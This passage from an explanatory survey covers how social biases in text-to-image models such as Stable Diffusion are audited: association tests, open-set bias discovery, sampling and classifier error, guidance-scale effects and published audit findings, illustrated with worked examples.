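The difference could be a matter of chance, so the test shuffles the people. There are 20 ways to divide six pictures into a first and a second set of three. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one:

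p = Pr[ s(X_i, Y_i, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) ]

Only one division does. If Man 3 and Woman 1 trade places, the statistic rises to 0.20, so p is 1/20, or 0.05.

The effect size d expresses the gap between the two groups in standard deviations:

d = (mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)) / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

The men's mean is 0.05, the women's is −0.01, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.046, so d is about 1.3. The effect is large, since d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, but it is based on only six pictures.

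Friedrich and colleagues ran this test on CLIP. In a set of 40 pictures of men and 40 of women, the pictures of men were closer to science and those of women were closer to the arts (d = 0.63, p = 0.003). They found effects of similar size for engineering against caregiving and for career against family.

When they compared White men with Black women, the effect sizes rose to between 0.99 and 1.57, and they concluded that race amplifies the gender association. The evidence for this is weak. With only three pictures per group, there are 20 ways to divide the six pictures, as in the invented example, so the p-value can change only in steps of 0.05. They report p-values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. The comparison also changes race and gender together, and separating their effects would require including White women and Black men.

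This test is also only an indirect measure of bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures, because it examines CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only the text encoder. The two encoders probably have many associations in common because they share an embedding space, but the test does not measure this overlap. *I-CARE* (2026) describes a more direct version that embeds the generated images themselves, averages over seeds, and compares the similarities between groups before and after an attempt to remove a concept from the model.

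Steed and Caliskan caution that a positive result shows an association between the particular sets of pictures tested, and that it extends to "men" and "science" in general only if the pictures represent those categories well. They also note that a non-significant result does not show that bias is absent. They tried to reproduce 15 biases known from psychology in two image models and found 8 of them. The tests for the other 7 had only small sets of pictures.

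*Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (He, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) raises a more serious doubt about the test. The test found highly significant biases in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about people or careers. This could occur if the pictures of one group happen to share colours or layouts with the pictures of one idea. Auditors can check for this by first running their pictures through an untrained network. The choice of layer also matters, according to *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023), because some layers carry better information about a picture's contents than others. The same paper notes that the 15 standard tests leave out other biases, such as political ones.

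### Finding biases that nobody listed

Shares and association tests can only reveal biases that someone thought to include. Open-set methods are meant to address this limitation. A language model suggests possible biases, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, checks the generated images for them.

In OpenBias, the language model proposes possible biases from a set of captions, each with a question and a list of answers. For a caption about a chef in a kitchen, it might propose gender, age and type of uniform. A text-to-image model generates several pictures from the caption, the vision-language model answers the questions for each picture, and the entropy score measures how uneven the answers are. OpenBias computes scores for single captions as well as averages over many, so an auditor can see skews that an average would hide.

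*OpenBias* compared its scores with people's ratings. The two differed by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreed on the direction of the bias in 67% of cases. The method is therefore useful for finding possible biases to investigate, but not reliable enough to settle whether a particular bias exists. A follow-up paper, *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), also identifies which words in a prompt drive a bias.

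TIBET measures bias by comparing the images a model generates from a prompt with those it generates from altered versions of that prompt. The language model GPT-3.5 lists the kinds of bias that might affect the original prompt and, for each kind, writes counterfactual prompts, which change one detail of the original. For "a philosopher", these might include "a male philosopher" and "a female philosopher". The image model generates 48 images for every prompt, and a vision-language model answers questions about them. TIBET then counts how often each concept, such as "man" or "book", occurs in the answers.

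The Concept Association Score, or CAS, measures how much the lists for two prompts overlap. For each concept i, it takes the lower and the higher of the two counts, w_i for the original prompt and w′_i for the counterfactual:

CAS = Σ_i min(w_i, w′_i) / Σ_i max(w_i, w′_i)

Suppose the counts are as follows (again invented).

| Prompt | Man | Woman | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| A philosopher | 40 | 8 | 24 |
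| A male philosopher | 48 | 0 | 24 |
| A female philosopher | 0 | 48 | 20 |

The neutral prompt's score with the male version is (40 + 0 + 24) / (48 + 8 + 24) = 0.80. With the female version it is (0 + 8 + 20) / (40 + 48 + 24) = 0.25. The neutral prompt's pictures are therefore much more like those of male philosophers than those of female philosophers.

The mean absolute deviation, or MAD, summarises how uneven the K scores for one kind of bias are:

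MAD = (1/K) Σ_k |CAS_k − mean(CAS)|

Here the mean is 0.525 and each score is 0.275 away from it. TIBET divides 0.275 by the largest possible value, which is 0.5 for two counterfactuals, to get a final score of 0.55.

This score reflects both the people in an image and their surroundings, such as the books, so it does not measure attribute share. It also depends on the image model following the counterfactual prompts. If a model drew the same bearded White man for every version of "a philosopher", even when the prompt asked for a woman, all the CAS values would be equal and the MAD would be zero. Auditors should check that the counterfactual images match their prompts before trusting a low score.

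Chinchure and colleagues tested the language model's suggestions on 100 prompts, with five crowd workers judging each possible bias. The workers agreed with 90% of the suggestions, but the language model had proposed only 54% of the biases they considered possible. That share was 87% when the researchers counted only common social biases such as gender and age. When people rated how biased the pictures looked, their rankings correlated with the MAD scores at 0.51. The correlation was only 0.07 for a version of the method that compared CLIP embeddings of the pictures instead of lists of concepts.

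Both methods propose biases by reading the prompt, so they may overlook something obvious in the pictures. *MineTheGap* (2025), which presents a method that searches automatically for biased prompts, gives the example "A person wears purple and black striped socks." OpenBias proposed only one possible bias for this prompt, the colour of the socks (purple or black), and none about the person. Across 200 prompts that MineTheGap selected as biased, OpenBias proposed only 19 different kinds of bias. This comparison favours MineTheGap, because its own score was used to choose the prompts, but OpenBias clearly failed on the socks prompt.

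*AutoDebias* (2025) instead asks a vision-language model to find the biases in the images. It reports 98.7% accuracy for general biases, but the test was easier than a real audit because human annotators had first removed the ambiguous images and kept only those that showed the target biases.

### Fixed lists and community review

Fixed lists are still useful alongside open-set methods. An auditor who asks the same questions about the same attributes every time can compare this year's model with last year's, while a language model may propose different biases on each run. However, a fixed list omits whatever its writers did not consider. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits of combined attributes rarely go beyond gender and race.

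A fixed list can also miss errors in the attributes it covers. Smith and colleagues describe a model that drew a woman feeding a boy when prompted with "boy feeding woman". Counting genders would give one male and one female, as the prompt required. They also cite pictures of people with "White torsos with Black limbs", which a classifier that analyzes only faces would label as ordinary portraits.

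People can notice such problems without a list, and members of a depicted group may notice some that outsiders miss. A wheelchair user, for example, may see that a generated wheelchair could not be steered, or that every disabled person in a batch looks sad. In the interviews and focus groups that Smith and colleagues reviewed, participants pointed out stereotypes about disability, culture and social class as well as gender and race, and described many of them as disparaging.

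Community review can also reveal harm when a system produces no image. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mack and colleagues in which a user asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and the system replied that the request might violate its content policy. An audit that analyses only finished images would leave this prompt out of its results.

Crowd workers cannot replace this kind of review. TIBET's recall of 87% means that the language model proposed most of the social biases that crowd workers recognised. If neither the workers nor the model knew about a stereotype of a small ethnic group, missing it would not lower the figure.

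Reviewers can look at only a small number of images, so they are poor at estimating proportions. Those who see only images of their own group cannot tell whether a flaw is specific to that group. Members of a group may also disagree about what is offensive, so a small panel cannot represent everyone in the group.

Auditors can make up for some of these limits by counting how often the problems reviewers notice occur. After a report like the one about bipolar disorder, for example, they could send the system the same request many times, changing only the health condition named, repeat each version, and compare the refusal rates with those for requests that mention no condition.

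## How far can an audit's numbers be trusted?

The measured share of women in a batch of pictures can differ from the model's true share because the batch is unrepresentative by chance or because the classifier mislabelled some of the people. The true share also depends on the generation settings, so even an accurate figure may not apply to a user who has changed them.

### Sampling error

If a model draws women with probability p and an auditor generates n independent images, the standard error of the measured share is

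SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one. With 250 images and a true share of 50%, it is 3.2 percentage points. In about 95% of such batches, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2 points, of the true share.

That margin is wider than the 46–54% band of Friedrich and colleagues. With their 250 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced occupation falls outside the band about one time in five, so a model balanced on all 150 occupations would still fail on about 28 of them. Skewed occupations can also pass, and one with a true share of 42% does so in about one batch out of nine.

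Reducing the margin of error to 4 points takes about 600 images. A balanced occupation then passes about 95% of the time. Showing that an occupation's true share lies within the 46–54% band takes more images, because the whole margin must fit inside the band. With 600 images, it fits only if the measured share is exactly 50%. With 2,400 images, the margin is 2 points, so any measured share from 48% to 52% is enough.

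Shares near 0% or 100% need fewer images for the same margin. If the true share is 5%, the margin with 250 images is 2.7 points. The formula fails when a batch contains no women, because it then gives a margin of zero. Roos and colleagues avoid this problem by using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from exact binomial probabilities. If none of 250 images shows a woman, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true share is about 1.2%.

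Audits of combined attributes have much larger margins of error because each group contains only part of the batch. The table shows these margins for 250 pictures of firefighters divided evenly among the groups.

| Share of women among | Pictures available | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All firefighters | 250 | ±6 points |
| Firefighters in one of six racial groups | about 42 | ±15 points |
| Firefighters in one racial group and one of four age bands | about 10 | ±30 points |

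Real models don't generate all groups equally often, so the rarest groups, often the ones an auditor most wants to examine, have the widest margins of error. Even if all 48 combinations of race, gender and age were equally likely, more than a fifth of batches would be missing at least one.

### Labelling error

More images reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about a classifier that makes more mistakes with one group than another. Let p be the true share of women, s the fraction of women whom the classifier labels as women, and f the fraction of men whom it labels as women. The observed share q is then

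q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the correctly labelled women and the second counts the men mislabelled as women. Suppose s is 90%, f is 3%, and half of the people are women. The audit then reports an average of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 46.5% women, however many images it uses. With 250 images, the result for a balanced occupation would fall outside the 46–54% band about two times in five, instead of one in five without labelling errors.

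The direction of the error depends on the true share of women. If only 10% of the people are women, more men are mislabelled as women than women as men, and the observed share is 11.7%. If 90% are women, the observed share is 81.3%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true share of about 23%.

An auditor who knows both rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here that gives (0.465 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.50, the true share. The division also widens the sampling margin from 6.2 points to 7.1. This wider margin still assumes the auditor knows s and f exactly, but an estimate of s from 100 pictures of women would have its own margin of about 6 points.

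*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) presents CLEAM, a more elaborate correction for classifier error. It tests CLEAM on images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, sampled in known shares to stand in for a generator's output. For "young" and "attractive", two attributes that are hard to classify, the remaining errors were 0.68% and 0.94%. Because the test used no generated images, it does not show that classifier error rates measured on photographs also hold for generated faces.

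The simple formula fails if s and f do not describe the images under audit. Generated faces may be smoother or more distorted than the photographs used to measure the classifier's accuracy. The rates can also differ between occupations. Suppose helmets hide people's hair, so the classifier recognises only 70% of female firefighters as women and mislabels 1% of the men. If half of the firefighters are women, the observed share is 35.5%, and correcting it with the average rates of 90% and 3% raises it only to 37.4%.

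The correction can make a good estimate worse. Suppose the classifier recognises 97% of female nurses and labels 8% of male nurses as women. If 80% of the nurses are women, the observed share of women is 79.2%, which is almost right. Correcting it with the average rates raises it to 87.6%.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven gender detectors with human labels. The study used 100 prompts about professions, personalities, activities, objects and places, and generated 20 images per prompt from each of three models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two annotators independently labelled all 6,000 images, agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), and then discussed their differences.

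The table gives the accuracy of five of the detectors on images where the annotators could identify a gender. The last column gives the result of the formula above for a batch in which half the people are women.

| Detector | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Observed share of women if the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 44.8% |
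| BLIP-2 (vision-language model) | 88.3% | 98.8% | 44.8% |
| MiVOLO (age and gender classifier) | 81.4% | 98.8% | 41.3% |
| Face++ (commercial service) | 77.1% | 98.1% | 39.5% |

All five classifiers mislabelled women more often than men. This could affect Friedrich and colleagues' audit, which relied on FairFace alone. If FairFace made mistakes at the same rates on their images, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would be measured as 44.8% women on average, outside their fair boundary, and one measured at 50% would have 56% women. Their images were close-ups of faces from an older model, so the actual error rates may have been different. They warned that they could not guarantee the classifier was free of bias.

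A detector also has to recognise images that it should not label. The annotators could not determine a gender in 12.48% of the images because they showed several people, nobody, or a person whose face was hidden or blurred. CLIP assigned a gender to all of these, whereas FairFace's face detector removed 71.56% of them and kept 98.44% of the clear images.

Discarding the images on which a classifier is least confident can make the audit worse. CLIP-Prob, a variant that drops images below 90% confidence, correctly labelled 98.2% of the clear images it kept, but it discarded 81% of all clear images. It overestimated Dreamlike's overall bias by 26.95%, which moved that model from least biased to second most biased of the three.

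Part of this inflation can come from sampling error. Lyu and colleagues score each prompt by the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total, and then average the scores over all prompts. Because the differences are absolute, chance imbalances in either direction count as bias. A balanced model would average 0.18 with 20 images per prompt, but 0.375 with 4 images, about the number CLIP-Prob leaves.

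An audit's overall bias score can also be accurate even when many of its labels are wrong. MiVOLO came within 3% of the true bias score for all three models, closer on average than FairFace, although it mislabelled almost a fifth of the women. Mislabelling women as men exaggerates the skew in mostly male occupations and understates it in mostly female ones, so the errors can cancel out when averaged across occupations.

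Lyu and colleagues then built their own detector, which uses a face detector to remove unclear images, excludes pictures with a second prominent person, crops the rest and applies CLIP. Its overall scores were within 1.23% of the human ones for every model, but it recognised 92.4% of women compared with 99.0% of men. Because they based the design on errors found in these images, it may be less accurate on new ones.

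Skin tone is harder to label than gender. Jin and colleagues tested an earlier method that averages the colour of the skin pixels and picks the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale. Its precision on synthetic faces was 0.36, compared with 0.90 for their own classifier, which also uses facial features. Tones 5 and 6 cover much of the colour space, so the earlier method assigned too many faces to the middle of the scale. However, the 0.90 figure overstates how precise the classifier is for their audit, because it counts labels that are one tone off as correct. The audit groups the ten tones into pairs, so an error of one tone can put a person in the wrong group.

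### When a correction and its audit share a classifier

A classifier's mistakes are most dangerous when developers use it both to build a correction and to judge the result. One fine-tuning method, which Kim and colleagues call FT, generates images during training, classifies the people in them, and adjusts the model to move the shares closer to their targets. If its classifier has the 90% and 3% rates from the earlier example, training until the observed share reaches 50% produces a true share of 54%, but an audit with the same classifier would still measure 50% and find no error.

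Training can also exploit the classifier. The method changes the model in whatever way alters the labels, which may not change how people would describe the pictures. For example, longer hair or heavier make-up might be enough to change a label. The new labels would count as progress in the audit even if viewers disagreed with them.

The problem can arise even without training on the classifier's output. Kim and colleagues' StayFair method changes no weights, but they use CLIP to measure the shares of women they compare when choosing how far to shift the empty prompt, and again in their evaluation. They also discard images below 70% confidence, a milder version of the filter that failed in CLIP-Prob. Their results could therefore partly reflect changes in which images CLIP can classify, and their study does not show how large any such error is.

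A correction can also change the error rates of an independent classifier. Friedrich and colleagues tried several other wordings for their fairness instructions, and some produced people whose gender was less clear. The FairFace classifier was highly uncertain about these images, so the researchers could not tell how much of the worse result came from the correction and how much from the classifier's labels.

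Using a different classifier for the final audit helps, but two classifiers trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes. A stronger check is to have people label a random sample of pictures from before and after the correction, without knowing which is which. The auditor can then estimate s and f separately for the two sets.

### Guidance scale and sampler

Even with perfect labels, an audit's results describe a model only at the settings used. Kim and colleagues tested how often the drift towards men in FLUX.2 reinforces a real majority by comparing the lowest and highest of their five scales for 25 occupations, each in four prompt wordings. Raising the scale increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for occupations that are mostly male in the US workforce, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for mostly female ones. An audit at a single low scale would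 miss much of the skew towards men.

The guidance scale also affects corrected models. Kim and colleagues tested FT and another correction, UCE, at scales from 2.5 to 12.5 after tuning both at 7.5. For the average occupation, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across these scales was 19.3 points with FT, 13.2 with UCE and 10.2 with Fair Diffusion. Fair Diffusion's fairness instruction lost influence at high scales, where the ordinary prompt guidance became stronger than the added term.

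These gaps include some sampling error, because the highest of five noisy measurements will exceed the lowest even if the true share never changes. With 100 independent images per scale and a constant true share of 10%, the gap would average about 7 points. Kim and colleagues generated 100 images per scale for each of three seeds. If they reused the same starting noise at every scale, this error would be smaller.

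The choice of guidance scales also affects what an audit can detect. In a toy experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with digits standing for occupations and colours for genders. Without guidance, the shares of red digits were about 2 percentage points from those in the training data. The gap grew as guidance increased, and about two-thirds of that growth occurred between the two lowest scales tested. An audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that starts at a scale of 2.5 could therefore miss most of the effect of guidance.

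The sampler, which carries out the denoising steps, can also determine whether a model appears to amplify bias. Roos and colleagues trained small models on digits with coloured backgrounds and on faces in which age and gender were strongly linked. The same trained model could produce images that were less skewed than its training data when guidance was weak or steps were few, and more skewed when guidance was strong or steps were many. In the digit experiments, adding fresh noise during sampling affected the skew only when it was added in the middle of the process.

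Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors that push some pictures off the most common paths, leaving more room for rare combinations. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, picture quality levelled off as they added steps, while the share of lawyers shown as men kept rising. That share rose by almost 4 points, which chance does not explain, because even the smallest batch, with 673 images, gives a margin of error of about 0.9 points at the highest share.

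### Estimating fairness across scales without generating every image

Auditing many guidance scales directly requires generating a new batch of images at each one. In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. It uses causal abstraction, which replaces a complicated system with a simpler one that should reproduce a particular effect of an intervention. Here the intervention is setting the guidance scale, and the effect is how masculine the people in the finished images look.

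For each prompt, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 seeds at six guidance scales between 0 and 9. They decoded the latent at every denoising step into a picture and used CLIP to give it a masculine score between 0 and 1, so each generation became a short series of scores. They then trained a small transformer on 800 of the seeds to predict how the score changes from one step to the next, given the guidance scale and up to 25 earlier scores. To audit a new scale, the auditor supplies a starting score and the transformer simulates the rest without generating a picture.

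A single score leaves out most of the information in a latent. Pairs of latents with almost identical scores partway through generation often ended with very different ones. The transformer therefore predicts a range of possible changes and draws one at random. Rahman and colleagues prove that this loss of information need not bias the audit. Nothing inside the generation process influences the choice of guidance scale, so a model that learns the distribution of scores at each scale also correctly predicts the effect of setting that scale. The guarantee depends on how well the transformer has learned the distribution.

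For every scale w, the auditor averages the final scores to get ρ(w) and measures the distance from a reference ρ*, such as 0.5. The audit uses the largest distance over K scales:

Φ = max |ρ(w) − ρ*|

With N simulated samples per scale, the interval around the estimate extends

ε = √( ln(2K/α) / (2N) )

in each direction, where 1 − α is the confidence level. For eight scales, 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, ε is 0.05. The model meets the criterion if the whole interval lies at or below the tolerance, which Rahman and colleagues set at 0.10, and violates it if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

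| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468, violation | 0.162–0.263, violation |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506, violation | 0.338–0.439, violation |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168, inconclusive | 0.041–0.142, inconclusive |

To check the simulations, Rahman and colleagues compared them with real outputs from 200 unused seeds at eight scales that the transformer had not seen in training. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. In 18 of the 24 combinations of prompt and scale, it was no larger than the 95th percentile of distances between random resamples of the real outputs. A perfect simulator should exceed that limit in only about one of the 24, so the six combinations that exceeded it suggest real errors in the simulations.

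The intervals in the table do not include these errors. Running more simulations would narrow the intervals (10,000 samples would reduce ε to 0.016) but would not make the transformer more accurate. The violations for the standard model are convincing because the gaps are so large. The result for the scientist prompt is less convincing because it had the largest simulation error, 0.093, which is almost as large as the tolerance.

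CLIP produces both the training scores and the outcome measure, so its labelling errors affect both. The average score also doesn't show what share of the images have an attribute. An average near 0.5 could mean an even split between men and women, or it could mean that CLIP cannot classify many of the faces, since the scientist in the prompt wears goggles.

Each simulated sample took 0.259 seconds and each real image 5.035 seconds, a 19.4-fold speed-up. The speed-up excludes the 6,000 real images generated beforehand for each prompt (4,800 to train the transformer and 1,200 held out), which would take about 8.4 hours at 5.035 seconds each. An auditor would have to simulate about 6,300 images instead of generating them before saving any time, even ignoring the time needed for training and for scoring the intermediate pictures. An audit of eight scales with 1,000 samples each would need 8,000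 images, so the saving would be small at best. It would grow if the auditor tested many more scales for the same prompt, but a new prompt requires new training data.

Drawing a smooth curve through the averages at the six measured scales would be even simpler, and Rahman and colleagues' results do not show that the transformer does better than such a curve. Their method may be more useful when a company will not let outsiders run its model. The company could supply the recorded generations, and the auditor could train the transformer and test other scales independently. The auditor would still need to verify that the records came from the model the public uses.

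## What have audits found?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unusually easy to audit because its weights and training images were both public. Researchers could check whether its pictures were skewed and whether the model had amplified the skew in its training images. They found skews in most occupations but disagreed about the amplification. Companies rarely publish the training data of newer models, so audits of those models usually cover only the output.

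### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training images

In a 2023 audit, Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of more than 150 occupations and compared them with the 1.83 million LAION-5B images that CLIP had matched to the prompts. In the training images, women were less common in science and engineering jobs and more common in arts and caregiving jobs.

The gender skew was larger in the generated images than in the training images for 56% of occupations, smaller for 22%, and within four percentage points of the training skew for the other 22%. It grew for firefighters, stayed about the same for coaches and shrank for designers. Teachers were almost evenly split between men and women in the training images but not in the generated ones. The median share of women was also further from 50% in the generated images, both for occupations that were mostly female in the training data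 and for those that were mostly male.

Chance does not explain why increases were so much more common than decreases. With 250 images, an occupation whose skew had not changed would still fall outside the four-point margin up to a fifth of the time, but about equally often in either direction. However, the percentages count occupations and don't measure how large the changes were.

In association tests, CLIP linked men with science and placed pictures of people who looked Arab-Muslim or African-American closer to unpleasant images.

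### The amplification dispute

A model learns to reproduce its training data, so it is not obvious why it would exaggerate a skew. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, suspected that much of the exaggeration came from comparing unlike things. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named it and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, and photos of the person smiling and at work. They used CLIP to label gender in both sets.

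They measured amplification for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the generated images are further from an equal split. The training images of engineers were 25% women and the generated ones 10%, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4. (They left out occupations whose skew changed direction.)

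Training captions often state a person's gender, while audit prompts deliberately leave it out. People who write captions also seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. The captions gave it for 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. Among the engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest. The two groups were about equal in size, since the overall share of women was 25%. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that don't state a gender, and women made up 10% of the generated images, the same share as in the training images with those captions. If A is measured against those training images alone, it is 40 − 40, or zero.

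Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Training captions containing the word "president" covered the presidents of companies, clubs and sports teams, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using, for each occupation, the 500 captions whose text embeddings were closest to the prompt's.

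| Training images used for comparison | Amplification in version 1.4 (points) | Amplification in version 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without a stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions, without a stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Better matching thus removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Using the training captions themselves as prompts left only 0.68 points of amplification in version 1.4. This is partly because many of the captions stated a gender, and the model followed it 98.41% of the time. For captions without a stated gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still low.

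The remaining 4.35 points vary widely with the prompt. In version 1.4, the remaining amplification was 1.11 points for prompts asking for a photo of a face, which was not significantly different from zero, and 8.72 points for those asking for a portrait photo. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain this remainder, and they did not separate the effects of CLIP's text encoder and the denoising network.

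It is unclear how much of this criticism applies to Friedrich and colleagues, who selected training images by their similarity to the prompt and ignored the captions. Their search would have found images of heads of state for "president", which avoids one mismatch. But it could also have included pictures captioned "female firefighter", which would make the training data look more balanced than what the model learned about the plain word "firefighter". CLIP's biases could instead have made the data look more skewed, by ranking male firefighters higher. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the closest equivalent is the comparison between the face prompt and the most similar captions, including those that state a gender. For version 1.5, that comparison gives an average amplification of 4.01 points, almost exactly the margin that Friedrich and colleagues allowed before counting an occupation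 as amplified.

Stable Diffusion probably did amplify some skews, but by much less than a simple comparison suggests. Either way, people who type "an engineer" get 10% women. The dispute matters more for developers, because if the skew comes from how people write captions, balancing the number of women and men in the training images will not be enough. A model trained on equal numbers of male and female mechanics could still learn that "mechanic" without a gender usually means a man. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts people use.

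### Other early audits

Two other audits from 2023 helped establish the field. Bianchi and colleagues studied prompts about traits and activities as well as jobs, and found that stereotypes persisted when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Smith and colleagues cite one of their prompts, "a person stealing", which produced people with dark skin although it mentioned no race. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, examined combinations of attributes and used embeddings to compare images, which reduces the need to assign each person to a gender or race.

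### The same occupation in a different setting

Most of these audits used prompts that name little more than an occupation. Real prompts often add a place or an activity, and a nurse in a supermarket need not look like a nurse in a hospital. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the setting changes who appears and what they wear.

The audit used 18 prompts for each of 92 occupations, 1,656 in all. Some prompts gave no context ("a photo of a doctor"), some gave a related context, such as a clinic, and others gave an unrelated one, such as a park. Four models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image) each generated ten images per prompt, 66,240 in total. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then described each image under 30 headings, including gender, age, clothing, objects, mood and camera angle.

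The gender labels appear reliable. When a prompt stated the person's gender, GPT-5-mini's label matched it in at least 99.3% of images for every model. For skin tone, the match ranged from 50% for FLUX.1 to 100% for Qwen-Image, though FLUX.1 may not have generated the skin tone stated in the prompt. Three people also labelled 1,200 images from all three kinds of context, and their consensus agreed closely with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.82).

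#### Gender barely moved

Kolli and colleagues highlight nine links between an occupation and a gender. The models mostly showed dancers, nurses and flight attendants as women, and carpenters, politicians, railway conductors, detectives, comedians and mechanics as men. The majority gender made up at least 94% of the images in every model, across all contexts combined. For nurses it was 99% in all four models, and the shares for different contexts differed by at most 5 points.

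They chose these nine examples to illustrate persistence, so the 94% is not an estimate for all 92 occupations. Their longer list includes lower figures, such as 82% men among the scientists from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 86% women among the housekeepers from FLUX.1. That list is also selective, because it contains only links that persisted in at least two models. The results show that a strong gender skew can persist when the scene changes, but they don't measure how often this happens.

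The gender skew may be less stable in occupations that are closer to balanced. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". An occupation that is already 99% female can hardly become more female, and it would take a strong cue to shift it toward men.

#### Why one average rose and the other fell

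Kolli and colleagues measure how concentrated the labels are with Bias Intensity, which has the same formula as the entropy score in OpenBias. A score of 1 means that every image has the same label. They calculate two versions of the score. The pooled version applies the formula to the images of all occupations together, while the within-role version applies it to each occupation separately and averages the results.

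Adding an unrelated context raised the pooled figure from 0.452 to 0.499 but lowered the within-role figure from 0.724 to 0.694. An invented example with two occupations and three kinds of clothing shows how both can happen at once.

| Setting | Nurses | Mechanics | Within-role average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 90% scrubs, 10% shirts | 90% overalls, 10% shirts | 0.70 | 0.14 |
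| In a park | 20% scrubs, 80% shirts | 20% overalls, 80% shirts | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Without a context, each occupation has its own typical clothing, so the pooled images are varied. When the context is a park, most people wear shirts. The images of each occupation become less uniform, but the two occupations look more alike, so the pooled figure rises.

The pooled increase of 0.047 is therefore not evidence that an unrelated setting strengthens stereotypes. Kolli and colleagues similarly interpret it as different occupations moving toward a shared default. The within-role figure is more informative about stereotypes, and it fell by 0.03, so occupations lost only a little of their typical appearance. For the headings that describe people, the within-role figure fell from 0.757 to 0.721.

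The pooled score for age was 0.978, which means that nearly everyone in the images belonged to a single age band. That could be a serious failure to show older people, but a score of 0.972 for camera perspective only means that most pictures came from the same viewpoint. Neither score identifies which label dominates or whether its dominance is harmful.

#### A score that one picture can change

The Context Consistency Score is meant to identify labels that are both common and stable across contexts:

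CCS = Prev / (1 + Δ)

Prev is the percentage of images with the label, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest percentage in the three contexts. If every dancer is a woman in every context, the score is 100 / (1 + 0) = 100. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image all reached this score. In FLUX.1, about 98% of the dancers were women and Δ was 4 points, so it scored only 19.7, although hardly any viewer would notice a difference between it and the other models. The average over the four models was 79.9.

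The score drops this fast because Δ is in percentage points, so a range of only one point halves it. If both quantities were fractions, the FLUX.1 score would be about 0.95 out of 1. The problem is worse because each model has only 30 images without a context per occupation. One male dancer among those 30 would create a range of 3.3 points and reduce the score from 100 to about 23.

The score can also rank labels in a misleading order. Qwen-Image put 50% of pharmacists in a coat in every context, which gives a score of 50. It drew 99% of nurses as women, with a range of 1.7 points, which gives a score of about 37. The pharmacist's coat therefore counts as a stronger association than the nurse's gender. Reporting the percentage and the range separately would avoid this problem.

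Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the links between occupations and labels did not change significantly when they reworded the prompts. But they tracked many labels, and the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images without a context. A label that is almost always absent will look stable under any wording. Camera labels were more common, at 23.5%, and were stable in only 64.9% of cases. The results for particular occupations are better evidence that gender skews survive rewording.

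### Are newer models less skewed?

In January 2025, Jin and colleagues published results for nine models, all tested with the same prompts and classifiers. The table shows scores for five of them, where 0 means every group appears equally often and 1 means every image shows the same group.

| Model and year of release | Gender score | Skin tone score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 0.584 | 0.507 |
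| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | 0.360 | 0.594 |
| SDXL Lightning (2024) | 0.772 | 0.728 |
| FLUX.1-schnell (2024) | 0.605 | 0.521 |

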